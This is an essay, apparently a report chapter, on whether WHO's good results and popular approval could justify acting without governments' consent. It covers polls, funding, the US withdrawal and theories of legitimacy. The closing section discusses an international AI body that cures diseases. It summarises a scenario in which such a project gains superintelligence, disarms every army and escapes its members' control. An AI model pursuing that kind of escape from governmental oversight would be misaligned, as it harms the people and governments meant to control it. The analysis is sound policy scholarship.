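At first, most people in rich countries thought WHO was doing well. In the summer of 2020, Pew Research Center's *How people around the world see the World Health Organization's initial coronavirus response* surveyed 14,276 adults in 14 countries. In the median country, 63 per cent said WHO had done a good job.

| Country | WHO had done a good job |
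|---|---|
| Spain | about 67% |
| United Kingdom | 64% |
| United States | 53% |
| Japan | 24% |
| South Korea | 19% |

In the United Kingdom, respondents rated WHO well above the national response, which only 46 per cent rated as good. An organisation in that position might hope to appeal to the public against its government, but WHO had no dispute with the British government that public support could have helped it win. Japan and South Korea had been among the first countries to have outbreaks, and Japan's deputy prime minister had attacked WHO for being close to China.

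People's ratings of WHO depended heavily on views they probably already held. In all 14 countries, people who liked the United Nations rated WHO higher, and in Australia the gap was 69 per cent to 26. In the United States, 70 per cent of Democrats thought WHO had done a good job, compared with 32 per cent of Republicans. President Donald Trump had been attacking WHO since the spring. Dellmuth and Tallberg describe in *Legitimacy Politics* how Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil also attacked it, while Angela Merkel, Justin Trudeau and Xi Jinping defended it. Many people probably heard about WHO's performance mainly from politicians like these.

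In *Expert authority and support for COVID-19 measures in Germany and the UK* (2021), Mirko Heinzel and Andrea Liese tested whether WHO's name could win support for unpopular policies. In a survey experiment in May 2020, when nearly everyone was following health news, some people read that WHO, a health ministry, a public health agency or a university had endorsed measures against the virus. On average, the endorsements made little difference. People who thought the institution had a lot of expertise were more supportive than those who read no endorsement, but people who thought it had little were less supportive. WHO's endorsement was therefore most useful with people who already respected it, and could put others off.

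WHO may also have warmer supporters inside governments than outside them. *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys from 2017 to 2019 of citizens and of 599 people in leading positions in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The surveys measured confidence in WHO and five other organisations on a scale from 0 to 3. The leaders averaged 1.8 and the citizens 1.4, and the leaders were more confident in all six organisations. The gap was widest for senior civil servants, at 0.6 points. A secretariat that plans to rely on citizens against governments is assuming the opposite, that citizens are the warmer supporters. However, the leaders were not a random sample, and in the Philippines they were slightly less confident than the public.

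### Money from the public

The pandemic gave WHO an unusually good chance to raise money from individuals. In March 2020, it launched the Covid-19 Solidarity Response Fund with two charitable foundations. Anyone could donate online, and celebrities and technology companies promoted the fund. By the end of 2021, it had raised about $256 million from more than 670,000 donors, including large companies. Some of the money went to other bodies, such as UNICEF and the World Food Programme.

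The fund was a great success for a public appeal, but it raised about a fifth as much as the American government contributed in 2022–23, even with help from companies and during the worst pandemic in a century. *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization* puts that contribution at $218 million in dues and $1.065 billion in voluntary money. To replace it, WHO would need nearly 26 million donations of $50 from ordinary donors in every two-year budget.

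In May 2020, WHO's leaders helped to set up a permanent body, the WHO Foundation, to raise private money. The foundation hoped to raise $1 billion within a few years. Researchers writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2025 counted about $83 million in donations by the end of 2023, and found that most of it came in large gifts from donors whom the foundation did not name. The foundation also accepted about $2 million from Nestlé for Covid-19 vaccines, forty years after the code on baby milk. Companies and rich donors have their own interests, so an organisation that relies on them instead of governments may be no freer. The Gates Foundation, WHO's largest private donor, has long earmarked much of its money for polio.

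Rotary, an international network of business and professional clubs, is the best example of ordinary supporters paying for WHO's work on a large scale. In 1985, it set out to raise $120 million for polio vaccination, and three years later it had $247 million. Its members have kept giving for four decades and also lobby governments, so they are much closer to a loyal following than people who click on an appeal during a crisis. But they are loyal to the goal of ending polio, and WHO cannot spend their money on its other priorities. People in the advertising experiment with UNICEF likewise showed more interest in the cause than in the organisation.

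### America leaves

Donald Trump first tried to take the United States out of WHO in 2020, but Joe Biden stopped the process when he became president in January 2021. Biden's election thus kept WHO's largest source of money in place, though very few voters can have chosen him mainly for that reason. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ordered the withdrawal again, and it took effect a year later.

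HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from the political influence of its members. The US government was leaving partly because it thought WHO gave in too easily to other governments. Rubio and Kennedy's *Joint Statement* (2026), by the secretaries of state and health, also blamed WHO for restrictions that had ruined small businesses, although American governors and mayors had ordered those restrictions and WHO could only give advice.

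Pew Research Center's *Americans Give Early Trump Foreign Policy Actions Mixed or Negative Reviews* (2025) found that 52 per cent of the 3,605 US adults surveyed that March disapproved of the withdrawal, 32 per cent approved and 16 per cent were unsure. By the earlier formula, leaving would have lost the government votes unless people who approved were more than about 1.6 times as likely to vote on the issue as those who disapproved (52 ÷ 32 ≈ 1.6). But 58 per cent of Republicans approved, compared with 8 per cent of Democrats, so most of those who disapproved were unlikely to vote for Trump's party anyway.

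American support for WHO had also faded since the pandemic. Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans' views of the World Health Organization* reports that the share who thought the United States benefited "a great deal" from membership fell by 8 points between 2021 and 2024, to 25 per cent. Another third or so thought it benefited a fair amount, so a majority was still favourable, though not strongly.

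WHO looks far more popular in another survey. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies*, 79 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to belong to WHO, including 70 per cent of Republicans. The respondents had first read a briefing about the United Nations and considered arguments on both sides. They were also asked about membership in general, whereas Pew asked about something the president had just done. The result suggests that Republican opposition is weakly held and that information can shift it, though few voters will read such a briefing.

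Some US state governments tried to keep their own links with WHO. *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that California, Illinois, New York and New York City had joined a network that shares warnings about outbreaks. Colorado and Washington State followed. Members receive early warnings, training and help in emergencies, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Washington joins the World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*. This is one of the few cases in which local support got around a national government's refusal. But experts quoted in Devex's *What's behind US states joining WHO's outbreak response system* saw it as largely symbolic, and states cannot take America's seat in the Assembly or its place in the budget.

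### Who decides whether a member has left?

WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, WHO called them "inactive members" and later let them return for a fraction of their unpaid dues. The United States is a special case because, when it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice if it had paid what it owed. It had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which came to about $260 million according to RNZ (2026).

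In May 2026, members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the United States had not paid its debt. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* puts the debt at $280 million and quotes WHO's former legal counsel as saying that WHO still considers the United States a member. That status has not brought in the money or the American staff.

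Argentina announced its own departure after Trump's order, but it had never reserved a right to leave. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised against treating its notice as effective. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* recounts that the board of member states did not follow his advice and proposed that the Assembly acknowledge the withdrawal. The Assembly reached a compromise that only took note of Argentina's letter, according to Sassmannshausen's *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (2026). Argentina meanwhile stayed in the health organisation for the Americas and said it would follow the Health Regulations. The secretariat could advise on membership, but governments made the decision.

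### The cost of losing one member

As a result, members cut WHO's basic budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from a proposed $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025). Part of the cut was to planned growth, since the proposal was larger than the previous budget. Even after the cut, Free Malaysia Today's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026* (2025) reported a funding gap of $1.06 billion in November 2025.

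WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Cutting Up to 28% of Staff by June 2026* reported that 2,371 posts, about a quarter, were due to go by the middle of 2026. WHO abolished 1,282 of them outright and lost the rest through retirements and other departures. Tedros told staff that 2025 had been one of the most difficult years in the organisation's history. By September 2026 he was denying there was a crisis and ruling out another wave of cuts, according to *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026) by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

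Other governments did more than the public to limit the damage. In May 2025, they agreed to raise all members' dues by 20 per cent, and China promised $500 million over five years. China now pays the most dues, though The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. A critical report on a Taiwanese news site, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), found no trace of any payment from the $500 million 17 months after the promise. China has also nominated a candidate for the next Director-General. If the money arrives, WHO may become more dependent on a different government.

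### What the Pandemic Agreement says about sovereignty

After the first Covid-19 wave, members spent more than three years negotiating a treaty on preparing for the next pandemic. During the talks, politicians and online campaigns in several countries claimed that the treaty would let WHO order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. The United States left the negotiations before the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Slovakia had insisted on a vote in committee, where 124 countries supported the text, none opposed it and 11 abstained.

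The agreement reaffirms the sovereignty of states and specifies that nothing in it gives the secretariat authority to direct or change any country's laws or policies. It lists bans on travellers, vaccination mandates and lockdowns as measures that WHO cannot require. WHO had never had such powers, so the clause did not reduce its authority. Brundtland's warnings of 2003 would still be allowed, because they were only advice. But governments had given the secretariat wider powers after SARS, which killed fewer than 800 people. After Covid-19, which killed millions and made WHO better known than ever, they felt they had to promise their citizens that it could not tell them what to do.

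## Can good results and popular approval justify acting without governments' consent?

In the Pandemic Agreement, governments set limits on what WHO can do. Whether they had the right to set those limits is a moral question that the history of their disputes with WHO cannot settle. Suppose a health minister orders a vaccine programme to close its clinics in a country where most parents want them and children will die of measles without them. The minister has the power to do this, but it is much less clear that the minister has the right, or that the staff would do wrong by staying.

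### Authority that helps people act on their own reasons

The staff could appeal to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority needs no consent if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Raz proposes this in *The Problem of Authority* to explain what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

Obeying here means more than taking advice. A mother who accepts the programme's vaccination schedule uses it in place of her own guess about the best month for each dose, rather than weighing one against the other. If she reconsidered every dose, she would bring back the mistakes that the schedule helps her avoid.

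Raz added that getting the right answer to the question must matter more than deciding for oneself. This is clearly true of when to give a measles dose, but not of which religion to follow. It is less clear when a country must choose between vaccines and clean water, because its people may reasonably want to decide for themselves even if experts would choose slightly better.

Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. The programme might have authority over parents about when to give a dose, less over a paediatrician who knows as much as its own staff, and none over the health ministry's budget. Its success against measles would not give it a general right to overrule the ministry.

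Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, adapts an example from Bernard Williams as a counterexample to Raz's test. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because otherwise a more committed scientist would run it better. He can keep the job only by following orders without question, and by keeping it he slows production. George therefore acts better on his own reasons by obeying, yet the Nazis plainly have no rightful authority over him. A defender of Raz could reply that George only pretends to accept the orders, since he would disobey as soon as disobeying slowed production more. Christiano uses the case to show that a good theory of this kind is hard to build, but he does not reject all such theories.

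*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test also fails to identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. One reason to think so is that people often feel bound by a law their parliament passed fairly, even when a committee of experts would have written a better one.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. Christiano agrees, but considers this a weaker kind of authority because it depends on expected effects that people disagree about.

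### Serving the public without asking it

An organisation can achieve a great deal and still serve the wrong people. A vaccine programme, for example, might cut measles deaths while paying a manufacturer three times a fair price. Steffek argues that output legitimacy is democratic in the sense that results must serve the public interest.

Steffek, in *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations*, an earlier version of the argument, lists three conditions on which an organisation's ability to protect the public interest depends:

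- It keeps powerful actors in check, whether they are states or private interests.
- Its procedures produce well-informed and well-reasoned decisions.
- It respects human and civil rights.

The vaccine programme would meet these conditions if it refused to send extra doses to its largest donor's allies, based its schedule on trial data, and never injected anyone by force.

Steffek thinks that meeting them may require shielding an organisation from some political input. When participation increases, the additional participants are often those who can afford to take part. If the programme opened its planning meetings to everyone, a rich government might send a dozen officials and a manufacturer its lawyers, while mothers in rural Malawi might have nobody there to represent them. Steffek warns that some attempts to make international organisations more democratic could strengthen powerful countries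 and well-organised industry lobbies in this way. WHO's reliance on earmarked money suggests that he is right to worry about powerful donors.

Shielding has a drawback that Steffek calls technocratic paternalism. Officials act on the interests they assume people have, without ever having to face the ones people express. He wants arrangements that allow a broad debate about the public interest when one is needed but keep powerful factions from dominating it. This leaves open who decides when a debate is needed. If the secretariat decides, it can dismiss any inconvenient objection as pressure from a faction.

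This argument is hard to apply to governments, because a government may be one of the powerful actors that an organisation ought to resist, but it may also be the only body that speaks for its citizens abroad. Steffek makes a good case for protecting the programme's scientists from ministers who want to change the dose, but a much weaker one for running clinics in a country whose elected government has refused them. Steffek (2023), in *Triangulating the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, also notes that citizens expect fair procedures as well as balanced outcomes in international politics.

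### Why a government's refusal might count

Christiano defends state consent because of what states do for people, not because states matter in themselves. He hopes the world will eventually have much more centralised democratic institutions, perhaps even a world federation, but thinks attempting one now, or even within the next couple of centuries, would be self-defeating. For now, states are by far the most effective means people have of holding power to account, and democratic states can carry their citizens' views into international negotiations.

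States also maintain courts, schools, welfare systems and hospitals that have developed together over a long time, and outside rules can damage them. The vaccine programme might hire half the nurses from a country's hospitals by paying them twice as much. Measles deaths would fall, but more women might die in childbirth. The health ministry is responsible for both outcomes, while the programme is responsible only for measles. The government could therefore be sensible to refuse the programme, even if the programme's staff find the refusal perverse.

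Requiring governments' consent also lets countries experiment. Nobody knows the best way to end severe poverty, so Christiano thinks countries should be free to try different approaches.

Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, places limits on governments' right to refuse consent. He lists aims that every state has a moral duty to pursue with others: international security, protection against serious human rights violations, avoiding environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty and a decent system of trade. A state may refuse a particular agreement if it does so in good faith and proposes a workable alternative. Its position need not be right, as long as reasonable people could agree with it.

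Fighting disease is not on the list, but a measles programme for poor children could count as poverty relief. A government could then turn it down because it planned its own measles campaign, but not on the ground that vaccines do not work, a claim that goes against nearly all medical opinion. It would also be wrong to refuse in order to save money while its neighbours paid to eliminate the disease, or to insist on a separate system whose main effect was to wreck the common one. Christiano applies similar limits to leaving an agreement.

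In Christiano's theory, a state that refuses consent without an acceptable reason loses its immunity, and other states may pressure it or, in some cases, coerce it. This is the theory's largest exception to consent, but it gives little help to a secretariat that wants to act alone, because the other states judge whether the refusal is reasonable and apply the pressure. Neither the organisation's popularity nor its own opinion of the refusal settles the matter.

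The legal scholar Samantha Besson reaches a similar position with a different argument. In *Law Beyond the State*, she agrees with critics that consent does not by itself make international law legitimate, but defends consent on democratic grounds, as a way of dealing with reasonable disagreement. In Besson's view, consent counts only if the state respects basic political equality and consents freely, fairly and with adequate information.

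### Dictatorships and weak states

Many governments fail Besson's conditions. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government which systematically violates its citizens' rights cannot make an international organisation legitimate by agreeing to it, because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". Requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. Some people defend that veto as protection for weak states against strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states are a majority in most multilateral bodies, and generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies.

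Consent can also mean little when a weak democracy gives it. A small country can hardly stay out of the WTO, so it may sign rules it dislikes. Christiano accepts this objection too. He thinks fair negotiation requires something like equal bargaining power, or at least power in proportion to population and to what each side has at stake. He admits that the world is far from meeting this standard, and suggests public multilateral conferences and coalitions of poorer countries as partial remedies.

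Buchanan and Keohane propose a strong presumption that an international institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. One way to test for this consent would be to require members to reaffirm the founding treaty periodically. Not every democracy has to agree. For example, opposition from a democratic state that is fighting an unjust war does not discredit an institution that exists to restrain such wars.

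Even the consent of all democracies would not be enough, because it leaves out everyone who lives elsewhere. Álvarez makes a related criticism of Christiano's model in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*. Christiano summarises it as the charge that democracies inevitably favour their own citizens over foreigners. He concedes that rich democracies have a poor record on aid, farm subsidies and climate, but does not think this is inevitable.

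Buchanan and Keohane therefore add three tests:

| Test | What it requires | A failure by the vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violation of the least controversial human rights | Vaccinating prisoners by force |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative that would do much more good | Spending twice what national campaigns spend for the same protection |
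| Institutional integrity | Conduct that broadly matches its own rules and goals | Promising doses to the poorest and sending them to donors' allies |

Their real example of failed integrity is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

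An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of these tests, and more fully. Very good results can sometimes excuse failing a test, for example if an institution without integrity gives people important protection and every alternative is worse. Results matter a great deal on this standard, but they do not remove the presumption in favour of democratic states' consent.

Christiano objects that the standard does not explain how an institution's good qualities could give people a reason to follow a rule whatever they think of that rule. A mother could follow the programme's instructions when they were good and ignore them when they were bad. If the programme decided that scarce doses must go abroad, its past success would not by itself explain why she should accept the decision.

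The case for acting without consent is much easier to make when a government is starving or shelling its own people. In July 2014, the United Nations Security Council authorised aid deliveries across four border crossings into Syria without the Syrian government's consent. That government's refusal seems to have had little, if any, moral weight. The argument for overriding it rested on people's urgent need and the government's conduct, not on the aid agencies' popularity. The authorisation came from other governments, and Russia later used its veto to help reduce the number of crossings.

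### Who decides what a good result is?

Most people agree that fewer measles deaths are a good result, but many other results are harder to judge. European scholars have argued for decades about whether this matters for the EU. *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (Follesdal and Hix, 2006) describes the position of Giandomenico Majone, who sees the EU mainly as a regulator that corrects market failures. In his view, good regulation of this kind makes some people better off and nobody worse off. He fears that elected majorities would instead use regulation to redistribute money, and would sacrifice long-term interests to short-term ones. He would rather improve the EU's credibility through expertise, openness, review by courts and better scrutiny.

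Andrew Moravcsik (2002) also thinks the complaints are misplaced. *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’* compares the EU with existing democracies instead of an ideal one. National governments also give unelected bodies jobs such as running the currency, interpreting the constitution and regulating technical matters. The EU looks less democratic than a national government partly because it specialises in these jobs, while national governments still make most decisions on taxes, pensions and schools.

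Follesdal and Hix agree with parts of this but insist that a democracy needs competition over leaders and policies. Without it, they write, even a well-run system is closer to "benevolent authoritarianism". They also describe the common complaint that the EU adopts policies that most citizens in many countries do not support, such as large farm subsidies and a free-market approach to regulation.

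Follesdal and Hix have the better argument about the value of results, because few important policies have no losers. A safe vaccine in plentiful supply comes close to Majone's ideal. But if the programme has only 10 million doses, it could give them to the youngest children, to health workers who keep the clinics open, or to children in a war zone who cost three times as much to reach. Experts can estimate how many lives each plan would save, but they cannot settle, as experts, how much extra a society should spend to reach the worst off. People have to agree on what to count before they can judge from the results whether the programme has done well.

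Competition also gives people who dislike a decision a way to act on their objection. Voters who object to a national vaccine policy can support another party without rejecting the health service. If nobody can compete to run the international programme, its critics may see no option except to oppose the programme itself.

Moravcsik's argument is stronger as a defence of the EU than as support for the claim that good results and popular approval can replace governments' consent. In 2002, the EU's revenue could not exceed about 1.3 per cent of its members' economic output, and most laws needed at least 74 per cent of the governments' weighted votes. National governments and their voters were among the main checks on what it did. An organisation that its members no longer controlled would lose the limits that, for Moravcsik, make the EU acceptable.

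### Results that have not arrived

An organisation may seek authority on the basis of something it has not yet achieved. The EU law scholar Joseph Weiler criticised this practice in *In the Face of Crisis* (2012). He identified political messianism as a third source of legitimacy, besides input and output. He argued that European integration had drawn much of its appeal from the promise of a peaceful and increasingly united continent, rather than from how it made decisions or what it had delivered.

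Weiler thought this had helped the founders inspire people, but had also made democracy seem less urgent than reaching the goal. Such enthusiasm fades when the promised future disappoints people, and it can also fade when that future arrives and a new generation takes it for granted.

WHO's campaign against polio shows both the value and the danger of promising a result. In 1988, governments set out to eradicate the disease by 2000. Cases fell by more than 99 per cent, but the campaign missed that deadline and several later ones. People could reasonably keep paying for it because they could see its progress. But if WHO had also been given freedom from its members' control until polio was gone, each missed deadline would have been a reason to extend that freedom rather than end it.

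A promise can justify asking citizens for money and patience more easily than it can justify asking them for power. They can stop funding a project that keeps disappointing them, but they may be unable to take back power they gave up in return for a cure.

### Approval and authorisation

People can approve of an international organisation's results without authorising it to act without their governments' consent. Similarly, a woman cured in hospital may praise it to everyone, but her praise doesn't allow the hospital to vote on her behalf or operate on her sister. Even the consent form she signed before surgery covered only one operation, and she could have refused to sign it.

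Consent is an act that creates a duty, much like a promise. In Christiano's example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought to go because she promised, whether or not the lunch is a good idea. Approval, by contrast, is an attitude and creates no such duty. A person can approve of an organisation without knowing what powers it seeks, and can stop approving without breaking her word.

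Polls rarely ask people whether they want to hand over power, and when they do, the answers can be very different from those about general approval. In the Bangladeshi clinic study, hardly anyone wanted American officers to command the country's peacekeepers, although most people thought well of the United States. *Measuring democratic legitimacy within regional organizations* quotes the political theorist David Beetham, who holds that legitimacy requires "expressed consent on the part of those qualified to give it". People who tell a pollster that they like the vaccine programme have expressed approval, but the pollster has not asked them whether they agree to bind their country.

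Popular approval still has moral weight as evidence. If 90 per cent of parents under a dictatorship want an international programme's clinics, the minister who closes them can hardly claim to speak for those parents. This weakens the minister's objection, but it does not give the programme the minister's powers.

Parents can also authorise part of the work. A mother who brings her son to a clinic and agrees to the injection has given real consent, and arguably no minister should stop her. Direct support comes closest to replacing a government's agreement in cases like this. But her consent covers only her own child, so it does not allow the programme to ration doses, close a school or vaccinate children whose parents refuse.

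A referendum could turn approval into authorisation if the question specified the powers being granted and voters knew that the result would count. Someone would also have to decide whose votes to add together.

### Which public counts?

Suppose ten countries with a billion people between them belong to the vaccine programme. In eight of them, with 800 million people, 80 per cent want the programme to have power over national health ministries. In the other two, with 200 million people, only 30 per cent do. Overall, 640 million plus 60 million people are in favour, or 70 per cent.

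The same total could come from a very different pattern. If one country has 600 million people and 90 per cent of them approve, that gives 540 million. The other nine have 400 million people between them, and if 40 per cent approve in each, they add 160 million. The overall figure is again 70 per cent, but majorities in nine of the ten countries object.

Christiano considers a similar problem with China and Vietnam. If a majority of their combined population decided which treaties the two countries made, each person would have an equal vote, but China's population is so much larger that Vietnam could lose control of its own laws. Giving the two countries equal weight would only partly solve this, and would make one Vietnamese vote count for many Chinese ones.

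Buchanan and Keohane doubt that there is a global public to consult. People in different countries do not regularly discuss common problems with each other or agree on which problems they should decide together. Scharpf's point about shared identity also applies here, since the majority would be mostly foreigners. The 70 per cent figure combines a billion separate opinions and probably does not express the will of any one people.

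If the programme wants to open clinics, it can open them in the eight willing countries and leave the other two alone. If it wants to take doses or money from the two, their objections should count for more, because they would have to give something up. Christiano similarly thinks that power should be proportionate to what people have at stake. If the two countries' refusal would let a dangerous disease spread, the other eight also have a great deal at stake, and can demand a good reason for refusing. But that argument depends on the harm and on how good the reason is, so it would be just as strong if only 55 per cent of the billion approved.

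The 60 million people in the two countries who want the programme also matter. If they live in democracies, they can try to change their governments' minds. If they don't live in democracies, the majority against the programme may be doubtful, since people may have been afraid to answer honestly or have heard only one side.

### Approval that the organisation shaped

The programme may have helped to produce the 70 per cent approval through advertising, friendly journalists or AI systems that talked to millions of people. If its right to act depends on approval that it can create, it comes close to authorising itself.

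Ignoring all opinion that an organisation has influenced would be too strict. Governments and parties constantly try to persuade people, and the programme may be the only body with good evidence about its own vaccine. It matters more whether people could check what the programme told them and hear from its critics.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate institution must give outsiders, including those who want to challenge its goals, the information they need to judge it. Persistent refusal is enough to create a presumption against the institution. They compare this to buying a used car, where a buyer can reasonably suspect a seller who won't let a mechanic examine it. By this standard, popular approval would count for more if the programme published its failures and let hostile researchers study its data, and for very little if the programme controlled most of what people heard.

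People must also be able to withdraw their approval. Buchanan and Keohane say that accountability requires standards, information and some way to impose a penalty, and a poll imposes none. If approval of the programme fell from 70 per cent to 35, its staff could carry on as before, whereas a government that withdraws its consent can stop paying and send the staff home. Citizens would need something comparable, such as powers that expired every five years unless voters renewed them. They would also need someone outside the programme to count the votes and cut off its money if it lost. Courts and governments are the obvious candidates, but relying on them would restore much of the control that the organisation had hoped to escape.

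The people who benefit most from the programme may find it hardest to vote against it. Someone who depends on it for daily HIV drugs might vote to renew its powers simply because the drugs could stop if the vote failed. Buchanan and Keohane discount the consent of a small country that has no viable alternative to joining the WTO, and there is the same reason to discount the patient's vote. The vote would be better evidence of what the patient wanted if the drugs were certain to continue whatever the result.

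## Could an international AI body that cured diseases outweigh its members?

Several writers have proposed international bodies to build or control the most capable AI systems, and such a body might discover treatments for many diseases at once. Grateful patients might then protect it from the governments that set it up. No such body exists, so the only evidence comes from other organisations, polls about AI and a few proposals.

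### Who would control an international AI body?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. The one closest to a health programme would give poorer societies access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues compared it with Gavi and the Global Fund, which pay for vaccines and for treating AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. They also doubted how much it could achieve where people lack internet access, computing power and training.

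The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Forethought presents it as work in progress that its author does not expect to continue. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments built the first global satellite communications network.

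The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated according to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The rest would go to other countries and investors. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

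The United States could therefore take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values the AI should follow or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could not take these alone, but it could still block anything the others wanted.

Countries outside the project that agreed not to train the most advanced models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought thinks sharing the benefits would be fairer and would improve people's lives, but the main purpose is to discourage governments from stealing the technology or racing to build their own. Most of the benefits would go to governments in return for their good behaviour.

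Public support plays almost no part in the plan. Forethought considers an international project more legitimate than a purely American one but less legitimate than a UN-led one. It would also keep companies off the governing board, partly for legitimacy. It does not discuss winning over citizens, or what would happen if they sided with the project against a member government.

A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), describes a project that does become more powerful than governments, but for a different reason. In its scenario, AI could take over AI research and improve itself very quickly. The first project to reach that point might soon have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It could then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. Whoever controlled the project would decide what happened next, making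 it a world government in practice even if nobody had intended one. Forethought calls this speculative, and thinks it depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how far the gains stay inside one project.

Popular support would matter most while governments could still shut down an international AI project but might hesitate to close something that was curing their citizens. If the technology was improving quickly, a delay of even a few months could be enough for the project to become able to disarm every army, and it would then no longer need voters' support. This version of the substitution claim is more plausible than most because it requires neither lasting loyalty nor votes for a transfer of power, but it does require the cures to reach patients while governments can still stop the project.

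### How does a discovery reach a patient?

If the body's AI designed a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease, many other people and organisations would have to act before anyone could take it.

| Step | Who can block it | Who is likely to get the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | National regulators, ethics committees, volunteers who stay away | The hospital or university |
| Approval | The national or EU medicines regulator | Few people notice unless it refuses |
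| Manufacture and price | The manufacturer, or health services and insurers that will not pay | The company, or nobody if the price is high |
| Delivery | The health ministry, or a shortage of nurses and scanners | The government |
| Treatment | The doctor or the patient | The doctor |

A government could keep the body's products out without leaving the body. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes the same point about a rival plan, in which companies would build AGI and people around the world could buy shares in them. Under that plan, other governments could still regulate AI products at home and shut out a company that broke local law.

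AI may shorten the search for a drug far more than it shortens the trials. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents dementia have to wait to see which participants develop the disease. Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year from design to approval, but governments had paid for factories in advance, and so many people were catching the virus that trials produced results within months. With a slower disease, a dispute between the body and a government could easily end before the body had cured anyone.

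Approval does not guarantee that patients get a drug either. In August 2024, the British medicines regulator approved lecanemab, which slows the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. On the same day, the agency that assesses value for money for England's health service provisionally advised against paying for it, because the benefit was too small for the cost. A cure would have a much stronger case, but the health service might also have to pay to treat many more patients.

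A company that develops a cure can lose public credit for it, as Gilead did with hepatitis C. The American company began selling sofosbuvir in 2013, and combinations that included it soon cured more than nine patients in ten. But a course initially cost $84,000 in the United States, and many American states restricted the drug to people whose livers were already badly damaged. Senate investigators accused Gilead of putting revenue ahead of access, and many Americans came to see the drug mainly as an example of corporate greed.

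Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, negotiated a far lower price for the drug and later used cheap local versions. In 2018, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi launched a campaign that tested about 50 million people in seven months and offered free treatment to those infected. The World Bank helped fund it with a loan. But because the campaign ran as a presidential initiative, Egyptians who were cured would be more likely to credit the president than the drug's American inventor or the World Bank. If governments distributed an AI body's drugs, they would probably get much of the credit too.

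Doctors may be the hardest people to displace. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as their own diagnosis and treatment and 30 per cent were comfortable. Most accepted AI in several medical jobs only if a human reviewed its work, and about half thought AI would damage relations between patients and doctors.

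Among Americans, 37 per cent expected AI to improve patients' health and 36 per cent expected it to make their health worse. An improvement was expected by 55 per cent of people with high incomes, but only 25 per cent of those with low incomes. Adults under 30 have become more pessimistic since 2022, and 45 per cent of them now expect worse health. A working cure could change these expectations, and people might feel differently about a pill designed by AI than about being examined by one. Even so, the international body would start with much less goodwill than a vaccine programme usually does.

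Good examples of AI use can raise trust in AI, at least briefly. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,522 Americans that showed people 65 real uses of AI. The share who trusted AI rose from 41 to 55 per cent. Some of the most persuasive examples came from well-known hospitals. The Mayo Clinic had used AI to spot pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis, and Johns Hopkins had used it to cut deaths from sepsis by about 20 per cent.

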